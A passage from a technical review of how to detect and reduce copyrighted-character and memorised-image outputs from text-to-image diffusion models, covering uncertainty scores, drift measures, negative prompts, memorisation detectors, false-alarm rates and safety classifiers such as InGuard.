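He and colleagues describe a mismatch between a general prompt and the specific picture it produces. "Videogame plumber" could fit thousands of characters, so its aleatoric uncertainty should be high, yet the model keeps drawing the same one. Two of the measures from the PUNC benchmark would probably give opposite results for this prompt.

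The first is caption precision, the share of the caption that matches the prompt. Suppose the captioner writes "a cartoon plumber with a red cap a moustache and blue overalls jumping beside a green pipe". Only one of those 17 words, "plumber", is in the prompt, so precision is 1/17, or about 6%. The picture adds much that the user didn't ask for, so the score indicates high uncertainty.

The other measure is agreement between repeated generations, which 2XDM measures with two pictures. If every picture shows the same man in the same red cap, the score indicates low uncertainty. An operator who blocks uncertain prompts would therefore block this prompt using the first measure but allow it using the second.

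This is an inference from how the measures work, and it still needs testing. Franchi and colleagues did not run either measure on indirect prompts.

The nearest existing evidence about agreement comes from Chiba-Okabe and Su, who wanted to measure how original a picture is compared with what a generator usually draws. They estimate the originality of a picture $c$ for a given prompt as its average distance from $n$ samples:

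$$\text{originality}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(c, y_i)$$

Here

- $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are pictures that the generator draws from the prompt (they used 40), and
- $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of two pictures' CLIP embeddings.

With the prompt "a mustachioed character", SDXL drew a variety of people, and an official picture of Mario was further from these samples than they typically were from each other. With "an Italian plumber", the picture of Mario was closer to the samples than a typical sample was, which suggests that the samples clustered around him. Adding details such as a red hat and brown shoes to the prompt made the samples less like Mario.

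That supports half of the inference, since it suggests that at least one short indirect prompt produces pictures that converge on a character. It doesn't show that convergence is unusual, and there is good evidence that it isn't. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, generated 720,000 pictures with 12 models from prompts that left some detail open, such as the shape of a cookie. GPT-4o identified the detail in each picture, and they measured variety with normalised entropy:

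$$\hat{H} = \frac{-\sum_{v} P(v)\log_2 P(v)}{\log_2 |V|}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the share of pictures in which the detail has the value $v$, and $|V|$ is the number of possible values. A score of 0 means every picture has the same value, and 1 means all values are equally common.

In an example from Rassin and colleagues, 98% of the cookies were round. If round and square were the only possible shapes, the entropy would be 0.14. They say that a model has a default when at least 80% of its pictures share a value. For individual prompts, they found defaults in 49% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. Pictures from newer models tended to vary less. The average entropy was 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.32 for FLUX.1-dev. A filter that treated agreement as suspicious would therefore flag a very large number of harmless requests, such as those for cookies.

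Caption precision has the opposite weakness, because it also flags harmless short prompts. In the PUNC benchmark it flagged prompts such as "An image of goldfish", while 2XDM did little better than guessing at detecting them.

Combining the two measures seems more promising. Low precision with high agreement would mean that the generator adds a lot to the prompt and adds the same things every time, which roughly describes the problem with "videogame plumber". But it also describes a generator that always responds to a request for a cookie with a round, brown one full of chocolate chips.

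The combination could also miss longer indirect prompts, because precision tends to rise with prompt length. "Videogame, plumber" and a 60-word description might both produce Mario, but only the short prompt is sure to get a low precision score.

### Measuring drift towards a character

Another approach is to test whether a picture has moved away from the prompt and towards a specific character. Wang and Haverals (2025), in *Prompt-Character Divergence*, calculate

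$$\text{PC-D} = \cos\big(f_I(x), f_T(c)\big) - \cos\big(f_I(x), f_T(p)\big)$$

Here

- $x$ is the generated picture, $c$ is the character's name and $p$ is the user's prompt,
- $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and
- $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings.

For example, if a picture from the prompt "videogame plumber" had a similarity of 0.30 to "Mario" and 0.25 to the prompt, its score would be the difference, 0.05. In practice most scores were negative, and a score closer to zero meant more drift towards the character. If the user types "Mario", the two similarities are identical and the score is zero for any picture, so the measure only makes sense for indirect prompts.

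Wang and Haverals also calculate name proximity, the similarity between the prompt and the character's name, $\cos(f_T(p), f_T(c))$. It is meant to measure how explicitly the user asked for the character.

They wrote 20 prompts for each of ten characters, some as sentences and some as lists of keywords, and ran them on three generators, which gave 600 pictures. Three annotators then judged whether each picture resembled the character, without seeing the prompt or the scores. Splitting each generator's pictures at the median of both measures gives four groups. These are the percentages of pictures that the majority judged to resemble the character:

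| Drift | Name proximity | DeepFloyd IF | Playground v2.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.7% | 62.9% | 54.1% |
| High | High | 77.2% | 78.5% | 66.7% |
| Low | Low | 19.0% | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Low | High | 21.4% | 10.3% | 13.9% |

Wang and Haverals call the four groups model-driven risk, mixed attribution, safe co-creation and user-driven intent, in the order of the table. Drift is a much better predictor of resemblance to the character than name proximity. On DeepFloyd IF, 77% of high-drift pictures resembled the character, compared with 20% of low-drift ones. For high and low name proximity, the figures were 54% and 44%. A prompt check based on closeness to the name would therefore miss many prompts that produce characters.

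Some prompts labelled "model-driven risk" describe a character in detail, even though the label implies that the user wrote something vague and the model supplied the character. One describes a plumber with a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls in a game scene with pipes and coins. Most people would recognise Mario at once, but the prompt's name proximity is only 0.057. A list of keywords for Sonic the Hedgehog, including "Sega" and "Sonic boom", scores 0.673. Wang and Haverals acknowledge that name proximity favours keyword lists over sentences, so a detailed description written in sentences can score low.

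The correlation between drift and human judgement ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 across the three generators, but the paper elsewhere gives a range of 0.60 to 0.68, so the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini, a vision-language model that was used to check the picture for the character, reached 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the form of the question, with the best results when it was asked for a confidence score.

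Wang and Haverals would reply that they designed the measure to help artists see how much of a resemblance came from their prompt and how much from the model, not to compete with a classifier. In a pilot with ten users, it scored 4.3 out of 5 for understanding the model's behaviour, against 2.9 for the classifier. Helping artists in this way is a reasonable purpose, but the classifier is the better choice for an operator who wants to block pictures of Mario.

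On Playground v2.5, the best threshold was −0.145 for Spider-Man and −0.057 for Pikachu, so one threshold would not suit every character. The measure also needs the character's name in advance. Comparing each picture with a long list of names would take little extra computation, but it would not catch a character missing from the list.

Vision-language models are prone to false alarms. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) generated test pictures for five characters, including Batman and Mario, using descriptions that didn't name them. In one set-up, the detector found 80% to 100% of the infringing pictures, but only 40% to 65% of its alarms were correct.

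### Rewriting prompts and steering away from characters

He and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require retraining the generator. One is prompt rewriting, in which a language model turns the user's request into a longer prompt meant to avoid protected characters. DALL·E does this, so they had GPT-4 follow a version of what appear to be DALL·E's instructions.

The other is a negative prompt, a text that tells the generator what to avoid. It takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

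$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{negative}} + s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{negative}})$$

Each denoising step then pushes the picture towards the prompt and away from whatever the negative prompt describes.

When the user typed a character's name into Playground v2.5, the detection counts out of 50 were:

| | No negative prompt | Negative prompt: the name | Negative prompt: the name and ten keywords |
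|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 30.3 | 23.7 | 20.7 |
| Rewritten prompt | 14.3 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Prompt rewriting alone cut detections by about half, and the best combination cut them by 86%. That combination had a consistency score of 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.75 with no remedy, so the pictures still showed a cartoon mouse or a plumber when the user wanted one.

The formula may explain why negative prompts do little unless the prompt is rewritten. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the two predictions are identical and the bracket is zero, which leaves only the plain prediction for "Mario". If the prompt uses different words, the predictions can differ, and the bracket can then push the image away from him.

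A weakness of rewriting is that it can turn a direct prompt into an indirect one. GPT-4's rewrite of "Mario" omitted the name but described a middle-aged Italian with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of its five LAION keywords on average (0.67) than those that didn't (0.39).

The combination also reduced detections on the other open image generators, from 33.0 to 1.7 on SDXL, from 33.7 to 2.0 on DeepFloyd IF and from 24.7 to 4.7 on PixArt-α. It was less effective on the video generator, where detections fell from 28.3 to 11.3.

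He and colleagues also tested indirect prompts without rewriting them, using the character's name as a negative prompt. Detections fell from 21.0 to 10.3 for descriptions and from 19.7 to 12.3 for the five LAION keywords, but many characters still appeared.

Sarna and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges instead of GPT-4V. On Stable Diffusion 3, replacing each name with keywords reduced the share of infringing pictures from 78% to 38%, and adding the name as a negative prompt reduced it to 10%. Telling the generator to proceed step by step and make the result legally distinct from the original reduced it to 2%. However, negative prompts sometimes removed everything but an empty background, which avoids infringement but is useless to the user.

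Chiba-Okabe and Su went further with PREGen, a method that rewrites the prompt in 20 ways, generates a picture from each with a negative prompt, and returns the picture closest to all the others. On Playground v2.5, ordinary rewriting with negative prompts left 6.7 detections for names and 1.3 for descriptions. PREGen reduced these to 3.3 and zero. However, it has to generate 20 pictures for every one the user receives, and the result fits the original request less closely.

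PREGen treats agreement among pictures as a sign of safety, because the picture closest to the others should be the most generic. This works only if the rewritten prompts no longer suggest the character. If the prompt "an Italian plumber" were not rewritten, the most typical picture would probably look like Mario.

All the best results require telling the system which character to avoid. When He and colleagues used "Copyrighted character" as the negative prompt instead of a name, detections stayed at 30.3 for original prompts and were 17.3 for rewritten ones, no better than without a negative prompt.

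Detecting the character may not be very hard, at least when the user describes it fully. He et al. asked a language model whether each prompt resembled a copyrighted character. It caught 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of ordinary prompts. Searching a database of character descriptions for similar entries did slightly worse, catching 91% and wrongly flagging 4.4%. They don't report how either method handles prompts as short as "videogame, plumber".

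### What an uncertainty signal could add

An uncertainty score doesn't identify a character, so it can't supply the name for the negative prompt. At most, it could flag requests for closer review after a language model has approved them.

An uncertainty signal would be most useful for characters that the other checks miss. A language model may not connect a few plain words with a minor video-game hero, and a vision-language model may not recognise him in the picture. But if the generator keeps drawing the same distinctive figure from a general prompt, an operator has some reason to suspect copying before anyone identifies the source. This is speculative, since a generator may not have learned minor characters well enough to draw them consistently.

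An experiment could test it as follows:

1. Collect indirect prompts of between 2 and 60 words for a wide range of characters, including obscure ones.
2. Pair each with a harmless prompt of the same length and form, such as "hospital, plumber" for "videogame, plumber". Add harmless subjects that generators always draw the same way, such as round cookies.
3. Generate 20 pictures from each prompt at the same guidance scale.
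4. Have people who know the characters, but can't see the scores, mark every picture that shows one.
5. Calculate caption precision, agreement between pictures, and a combination of the two. Compare them with prompt length alone, a language model that reads the prompt, and a vision-language model that inspects the picture.
6. Set the thresholds on some characters and test them on others.

If matching the prompts for length removes most of the score's advantage, the score was mainly measuring prompt length. If it flags the cookies as often as the characters, it is detecting the generator's general tendencies rather than copying. The result would be positive if adding the score to the two existing checks caught more characters at the same rate of false alarms.

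The test would have to be fairly large. A language model that catches 94% of descriptions misses only about 13 out of 200, too few to show whether uncertainty helps catch the ones it misses. Collecting 100 misses at that rate would take about 1,600 indirect prompts, or 32,000 pictures, not counting the harmless ones. Short prompts and obscure characters would probably produce misses faster, and they are also the cases where the existing checks most need supplementing.

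## Experiments that detect memorised prompts

If a generator keeps drawing the same picture from a prompt that could fit many, it may be copying. In the extreme case, the prompt is memorised, and the model can return nearly the same training image whatever the seed. Researchers have built detectors that treat this certainty as a warning sign. They flag prompts to which the model responds unusually strongly, or for which its pictures vary unusually little.

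These detectors score far better than most of the uncertainty measures in the earlier experiments, partly because their target is easier. Whether a model reproduces a training image is a fact about the model, so the model's internal computation can reveal it. Permission to use the image depends on facts outside the model, so a detector would also flag a prompt for a memorised image that is free to use.

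Most of the tests use a catalogue of memorised prompts that Ryan Webster published in 2023. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, describe the three kinds of copying in it:

- A matching verbatim reproduces the training image that had the prompt as its caption.
- A retrieved verbatim reproduces a training image that had a different caption.
- A template verbatim repeats a fixed part of a training image, such as a product or a room, while the rest changes with the seed.

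### What the detectors measure

The simplest measure, which Wen and colleagues' in-generation check is based on, is the size of the prediction difference at the first denoising step, $d = \lVert \varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{empty}} \rVert$. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's block. If the prompt changed only two of those numbers, by 0.3 and 0.4, $d$ would be 0.5.

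At the first step, the block is pure noise. The prompt "a dog on a beach" fits a vast number of pictures, so it changes the network's prediction only a little. A memorised prompt matches one particular picture, so the network can already predict confidently what to remove, and $d$ is large.

Attention entropy, from Ren and colleagues, looks at how the emerging picture uses the 77 embeddings of the prompt. If $a_j$ is the share of attention that goes to position $j$, the entropy is

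$$-\sum_{j=1}^{77} a_j \log_2 a_j$$

Attention entropy is 0 when all the attention goes to one position and about 6.3 bits when it is spread evenly. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the signal as entropy that is more stable for memorised prompts. A plausible reason is that copying can depend on a few embeddings, which the model then relies on throughout.

Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, found that entropy and $d$ had a correlation of 0.20 for memorised prompts and −0.43 for ordinary ones, so entropy is not simply another way of measuring $d$.

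The third measure, from Jeon and colleagues, is the sharpness of the probability landscape. This landscape is like a map where each point is a possible picture and its height is the probability the model assigns to that picture for the prompt. An ordinary prompt produces broad hills because many variations are about equally probable, while a memorised prompt produces a narrow peak because even small changes to the stored picture make it much less probable.

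Sharpness is the curvature of the log-probability. For a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the curvature is $-1/\sigma^2$, so a peak one tenth as wide is 100 times as sharp. For a whole picture, the curvature is a very large matrix called the Hessian, with one row and one column for every number in the block. Jeon and colleagues use this matrix to extend the prediction difference, which makes their measure more informative but slow.

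*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) similarly describes memorised images as having fewer ways to vary.

Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) introduced the newest of the four measures in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*. A landscape is isotropic if it curves equally in every direction and anisotropic if it doesn't. In their test on Stable Diffusion, the log-probability landscape was mostly isotropic at high noise and became anisotropic near the end of denoising. They argue that the size of the prediction difference is a good signal at high noise but a poor one at low noise, where direction matters too.

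Their measure therefore adds a term for direction:

$$M = \gamma_1 \cos\big(\Delta_{\text{low}},\ \varepsilon_{\text{empty, low}}\big) + \gamma_2 \lVert \Delta_{\text{high}} \rVert$$

Here

- $\Delta$ is the prediction difference, $\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{empty}}$,
- "high" and "low" are the noise levels that the program tells the network to assume,
- $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, and
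- $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights, set to 2 and 1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The paper's formula uses scores, which are rescaled noise predictions. If the cosine were 0.5 and the prediction difference 1.8, $M$ would be 2 × 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.8.

The cosine is high for memorised prompts because, late in denoising, the model is moving towards the stored picture even without the prompt, and the prompt pushes it further in the same direction. An ordinary prompt tends to push it in a different direction. Asthana and Belagiannis also prove a lower bound on the cosine. Their proof is weaker evidence than the measurements because it assumes that the prompt's push is already close to a scaled copy of the empty prediction, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

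The program gives the network pure noise both times and never denoises it. The second time, it labels the noise as an almost finished picture. Asthana and Belagiannis offer an intuition for why this odd step works, but no proof.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

The usual test for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has four steps:

1. Take the 500 memorised prompts in Webster's catalogue.
2. Take 500 ordinary prompts from sources such as the prompt gallery Lexica, the captioned photographs of COCO, and GPT-4.
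3. Score every prompt, using one seed or averaging over several.
4. Report the AUROC and the share of memorised prompts caught at the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones.

That last figure is roughly the reverse of FPR95. It measures how many targets the detector catches at a fixed false alarm rate, so higher is better.

Asthana and Belagiannis give these results for the four measures, taking the accuracy figures for the three older ones from Jeon and colleagues:

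| Measure | AUROC, one seed | Caught at 1% false alarms, one seed | Caught at 1% false alarms, four seeds | Seconds per 10 prompts, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 84.6% | 11.6% | 13.0% | 0.05 |
| Prediction difference | 97.6% | 89.6% | 94.4% | 0.40 |
| Sharpness | 98.7% | 90.8% | 98.2% | 5.40 |
| Anisotropy | 99.4% | 93.5% | 98.4% | 1.10 |

The attention row shows that AUROC is a poor guide to how well a filter works. The attention measure has an AUROC of 85%, but at a strict threshold it misses nearly nine in ten memorised prompts. The measure did better when Huang and colleagues used all the denoising steps, catching 62% of them with one seed.

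The other three measures perform similarly. With one seed, anisotropy beats the plain prediction difference by about four percentage points, or 20 of the 500 prompts. The prediction difference still accounts for most of the detection, since the cosine term alone caught only 42%.

All of these checks take much less time than generating an image, which took 1.8 seconds when Mahajan and colleagues timed Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same type of graphics card. Per prompt, the prediction difference adds about 2% to that time, anisotropy 6% and sharpness 30%. In practice, the prediction difference can add almost no time, because a program that uses guidance already computes both predictions at the first step.

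On Stable Diffusion 2, with 219 memorised prompts and one seed, the share of memorised prompts detected at a 1% false alarm rate falls to 74% for both the prediction difference and sharpness, and to 79% for anisotropy. Attention entropy detects none of them. Asthana and Belagiannis note that most of these prompts copy only part of an image, which weakens the cosine signal.

There are three reasons to be careful with such high scores.

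With 500 ordinary prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate is five false alarms. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so small differences between the best methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The labels are also unreliable. Mahajan and colleagues tested 400 of the 500 memorised prompts with four seeds each, and 181 of those prompts produced no verified copy. This makes the detectors look worse than they are. On prompts that did produce a verified template or matching copy, the prediction difference at the final step had an AUROC of 100%.

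The detectors may partly be responding to the style of the text or to its familiarity, rather than to memorisation. The catalogue's prompts are captions from the training data, many of them for products, while the ordinary prompts come from elsewhere. On the 181 catalogue prompts without a verified copy, the same measure still had an AUROC of 93% against ordinary prompts, although some of the 181 may produce copies with other seeds. Training captions that the model has not memorised would make a fairer comparison group.

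### Checking at every denoising step

A detector can also monitor the picture as it forms. Huang and colleagues noticed that memorised prompts often produced broken-looking pictures with Stable Diffusion's default sampler, the routine that turns noise predictions into steps. They traced this to unusually large steps, which result when guidance multiplies the large prediction difference.

Their detector measures how unusual each step is:

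$$s_t = \left| \frac{\lVert \delta_t \rVert - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} \right|$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change to the block at step $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the size of that change for ordinary prompts. If ordinary changes at some step average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a change of 14 scores 4. The detector uses the highest score so far.

With one seed and the first three steps, the method caught 92.2% of memorised prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, against 91.6% for the prediction difference in the same test. It is barely a better detector, but it allows a correction during the run. When a step is too large, the program scales the numbers back to their normal range and continues. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this removed every measured copy and added about 0.01 seconds per picture.

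Checking a run repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector checks 18 steps, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary run has a 60% chance of triggering at least one ($1 - 0.95^{18}$). Real checks are strongly correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compare two ways to keep the chance for the whole run at 5%. One is to divide the allowance among the steps, which leaves 0.28% for each of the 18. The other treats the run as a single event:

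1. Run the detector on 383 ordinary runs and record the highest score that each one reaches.
2. Sort these 383 scores and use the 365th smallest as the threshold.
3. Raise an alarm on a new run as soon as its score goes above the threshold.

An ordinary run sets off an alarm only if its highest score is above the threshold. If new ordinary runs resemble the 383, each has at most a 5% chance of setting one off.

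The experiments tested both methods with two signals, one based on sharpness and the other on how spiky the network's internal activity is. Dividing the allowance gave false-alarm rates of 1.7% to 2.1%, which was stricter than necessary, while the whole-run method gave 4.4% to 5.0%. Both methods caught more than 99% of memorised runs, but with the second signal the whole-run method caught them noticeably earlier than dividing the allowance did. The whole-run method also needs only 19 ordinary runs to set a 5% threshold, whereas dividing the allowance needs 359.

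This result is useful to an operator, who cares about how many users the system bothers rather than how many steps look odd. But the test was easy, because it used a small model that draws tiny pictures without a prompt, and Jing and colleagues left out every borderline picture, meaning any whose similarity to the nearest training image was between 0.5 and 0.9. The guarantee would also weaken on a live service if users' requests came to differ from those used to set the threshold.

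### False alarms when memorised prompts are rare

In the standard test, half the prompts are memorised. The share on a real service is presumably tiny, so a flagged prompt there would be less likely to be memorised than one flagged in the test.

Joo and colleagues report what happens at several thresholds for the prediction difference on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Memorised prompts flagged |
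|---|---|---|
| 1.429 | 20.0% | 80.8% |
| 1.814 | 5.0% | 57.8% |
| 2.104 | 1.0% | 51.8% |
| 3.736 | 0.0% | 32.2% |

These figures are much worse than the 89.6% at 1% false alarms in the earlier table, although the measure is the same. Joo and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their memorised prompts come from the same catalogue, so the most likely causes are different ordinary prompts or some detail of the implementation. Bad labels can't fully explain it, because the 1.814 threshold still found only about 55% of targets when they counted only measured copies. An operator should therefore measure the rates on its own traffic before relying on published figures.

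To see what the thresholds would mean in practice, assume that 100 of every 100,000 requests use memorised prompts. The share of flags that are right is

$$\text{share right} = \frac{\pi\, c}{\pi\, c + (1 - \pi)\, f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of requests that are memorised (0.1% in this example), $c$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of ordinary requests that it wrongly flags.

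At the 5% threshold, the detector catches about 58 of the 100 memorised prompts but also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary ones (4,995), so only about 1% of its flags are correct. At the 1% threshold, it catches about 52 and wrongly flags 999, so about 5% of its flags are correct.

Most flags would still be wrong with a better detector. The best one in the earlier table caught 98.4% of memorised prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It would raise 98 correct flags and the same 999 wrong ones, so about 9% of its flags would be correct. At the 1% threshold in Joo and colleagues' table, about one request in 53 would have to be memorised for half the flags to be correct.

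The strictest threshold flagged none of the 500 ordinary prompts, but its true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as about 0.6%. In the example, that rate would mean 600 wrong flags for 32 right ones. Measuring it more precisely would take many thousands of ordinary prompts, which a large service could easily collect.

The operator's best choice depends on how much harm a wrong flag does. If every flagged prompt is refused, the operator turns away about 19 ordinary requests for each memorised one stopped at the 1% threshold, and about 86 at the 5% threshold. Most users would find either hard to accept. Moving from the 5% threshold to the 1% threshold prevents 3,996 wrong refusals and lets through only six more memorised prompts, so the 1% threshold is clearly better for refusals.

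The same detector is much more attractive as a trigger for a second check. At the 1% threshold, the operator has to inspect only about 1,050 of the 100,000 requests. Suppose the second check compares the finished picture with the training images, catches 95% of the copies that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The second check would then stop about 49 copies and 10 ordinary pictures, so 83% of the final refusals would be right. This assumes that it is no more error-prone on the ordinary requests that the detector wrongly flagged. Another 48 memorised prompts would never reach the second check. The 5% threshold reduces that number to 42, but the operator has to inspect about 5,050 pictures.

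Another option is to repair the picture instead of refusing the prompt. Joo and colleagues spread the model's attention over more of the prompt in the first few steps, then strengthened the influence of the prompt's words. They did this only for prompts flagged at the 5% threshold. On memorised prompts, average similarity to the training image fell from 0.549 to 0.348, and would have fallen to 0.208 if they had treated every prompt. On ordinary prompts, a score that predicts which pictures people prefer fell by an average of only 0.0065, from about 0.24.

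Mahajan and colleagues go further and repair only the copied part. They find it by brightening the noisy picture slightly and measuring how much the network's output changes. In an ordinary patch of sky, the network estimates each pixel by averaging its neighbours, so its output brightens by about the same amount. In a memorised region, the output changes much less because the network already has a stored answer. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the median change in output was 0.88 times the change in input for ordinary pictures and 0.41 times inside copied templates.

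In a test on 278 pictures with copied templates, adjusting the prompt for the whole picture left 20.5% of the copies in place and changed the rest of the picture heavily (0.708 on LPIPS, where 0 means no visible change). Adjusting it only inside the copied region left 9.0% and changed the rest much less (0.158). With repairs like these, a false alarm gives the user a slightly different picture, so a looser threshold is reasonable.

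### Older models and access to the internals

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which are old and open. Newer generators are hard to test mainly because there are no lists of memorised prompts for them, as Asthana and Belagiannis point out for Stable Diffusion 3. To make such a list, researchers have to find pictures that a model copies from its training data, which is difficult when the developer doesn't publish that data.

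*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) also studies rectified-flow models, a newer family that learns a more direct route from noise to picture. It reports a geometric signature that is markedly stronger in memorised runs. This suggests that the underlying idea carries over to newer models, although thresholds from Stable Diffusion would not.

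Memorised prompts are harder to detect in modified models. Realistic Vision is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for photographic pictures. On it, the anisotropy measure caught 78% of memorised prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate with one seed, compared with 93.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Realistic Vision test used only matching verbatims, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The detection rate for Mahajan and colleagues' method fell from 87% to 64%. A threshold that suits the original model can therefore fail on a fine-tuned version.

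All the detectors need the network's internal predictions, which anyone can compute for an open model. *MemGuard*, a public demonstration of the anisotropy measure, scores any prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4. An outside auditor of a closed service, however, sees only the finished pictures. The prediction difference also requires a model that can run with an empty prompt, and Mahajan and colleagues leave single-step generators to future work.

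### Copying a picture and drawing a character

All of these tests target pictures that closely match one training image, or a fixed part of one. A deepfake or a copied character doesn't have to match any training image that closely.

Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion typically needs a few hundred images of a person before it can imitate them. The model learns the subject's general appearance from many different pictures, and can then draw the subject in a pose and setting that none of the pictures show. The closest training image may therefore look nothing like the result, even though the subject is easy to recognise.

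Viewing probability as a landscape suggests why a detector could miss copied characters. A memorised prompt determines almost every detail of the image, so the probability is concentrated in a narrow peak. A character's name determines the ears, gloves and face but not the pose, background or style, so many different images remain probable and the peak should be much broader. The detector could therefore let the prompt through even if every one of those images would infringe.

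A prompt can also be memorised without involving a famous character or anyone's face. Joo and colleagues, for example, use a caption for a throw pillow with a blue guitar on it as one of their prompts. Reproducing that product photograph may still be a problem for its owner.

One memorised prompt in the same paper concerns the actor Emma Watson as Belle, a film character. Joo and colleagues want the model to draw a different picture of the same subject instead of reproducing the training image, and they present one such picture as a success. It is a success for the photographer whose image the model was copying, but it could be just as objectionable as the old picture to Watson, who may not want realistic fake pictures of herself, or to the studio that owns the film.

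The two problems overlap somewhat, because some memorised prompts are captions that name celebrities and characters, and a detector would catch some of those. A famous name may also produce a fairly large prediction difference even when the model copies no single image, because the name determines so much of what the picture must show. A researcher could test this by scoring prompts that name characters against ordinary prompts of similar length and detail, then removing every prompt whose pictures closely match one training image. If the AUROC stayed high, the detector would be picking up learned characters as well as copied pictures. The ordinary prompts should include subjects that are just as familiar but legal to copy, such as the Eiffel Tower by day or the Mona Lisa.

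## Experiments with safety classifiers trained on labelled examples

The detectors for memorised prompts measure how strongly a generator responds to a prompt, but not what it responds to. A classifier trained on labelled examples can supply that information. The developer labels requests or pictures as forbidden or allowed, then trains a program to predict the labels. Unlike an uncertainty score, the labels reflect the operator's policy.

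### What each check can examine

| | What it can examine | When it can act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The text, or the generator's embeddings of it | Before denoising starts | What the generator will actually draw |
| In-generation check | The network's activity, or a rough version of the picture | Partway through denoising | Details that appear late |
| Output check | The finished picture | After the full cost of generation | Subjects the checker can't recognise |

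Keyword filters fail on paraphrased and indirect prompts, as *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) points out. A classifier can do better by using the prompt's embeddings. For example, *SafeGuider* (2025) scores the embedding at the end-of-text position, where CLIP concentrates the prompt's meaning.

Classifiers that run during generation differ mainly in their input. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) uses the noise that the network predicts at an early step, while *FlowGuard* (2026) turns the unfinished block into an approximate picture. Both methods stop the run if the classifier flags it.

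Output checks have the most information available, but their quality varies a lot. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three of them with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, and the best of the three agreed on 89.2%.

### InGuard

None of the three open models that Hoag and colleagues tested refused many requests on intellectual-property grounds, so anyone who runs such a model has to add a check. *InGuard* (2026), released by a team at Alibaba in September, is designed for this. It works in three stages:

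1. A small network reads the average of the prompt's embeddings. It grades the prompt for pornography and gore, and predicts which protected character, if any, the prompt asks for.
2. The system blocks the prompt if either grade is high enough. If the grades are lower but still risky, or if the prompt asks for a protected character, it edits the embeddings to weaken the forbidden part.
3. About halfway through denoising, a second classifier examines an estimate of the finished picture and stops the run if it finds something forbidden.

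The system therefore never refuses a request at the prompt stage just because it names SpongeBob. It tries to draw something else, and the second classifier is meant to catch the cases where that fails.

The estimate in step 3 is cheap because of how these newer models work. At each step, the network predicts a velocity $v$, the full change needed to get from the starting noise to the picture. If $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished) and $x_t$ is the current block, the estimate is

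$$\hat{x} = x_t + (1 - t)\,v$$

Suppose one number in the block is 0.3 at the halfway point and its predicted velocity $v$ is 0.8. Its estimated final value is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. The network has already calculated $v$, so the only significant extra computation is running the classifier. This classifier scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower on F1, which combines precision and recall, than one applied to finished pictures.

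The Alibaba team tested InGuard on 10,000 prompts, most of them based on a vision-language model's descriptions of real images. A language model then inserted characters into some of the harmless prompts. In total, 2,499 prompts were requests for one of five protected characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants.

Requests for other copyrighted characters, such as Pikachu and Batman, count as allowed. This is an odd rule for copyright, but a classifier can learn it from labels. A generator may have learned Doraemon and Pikachu equally well, and no measure of its uncertainty could reveal that only Doraemon is on the operator's list.

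The comparison system, called the outer filter here, has a separate text classifier and a classifier for finished pictures. The results on five open models were:

| Generator | Safe, no filter | Safe, outer filter | Safe, InGuard | Disturbed, outer filter | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
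| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

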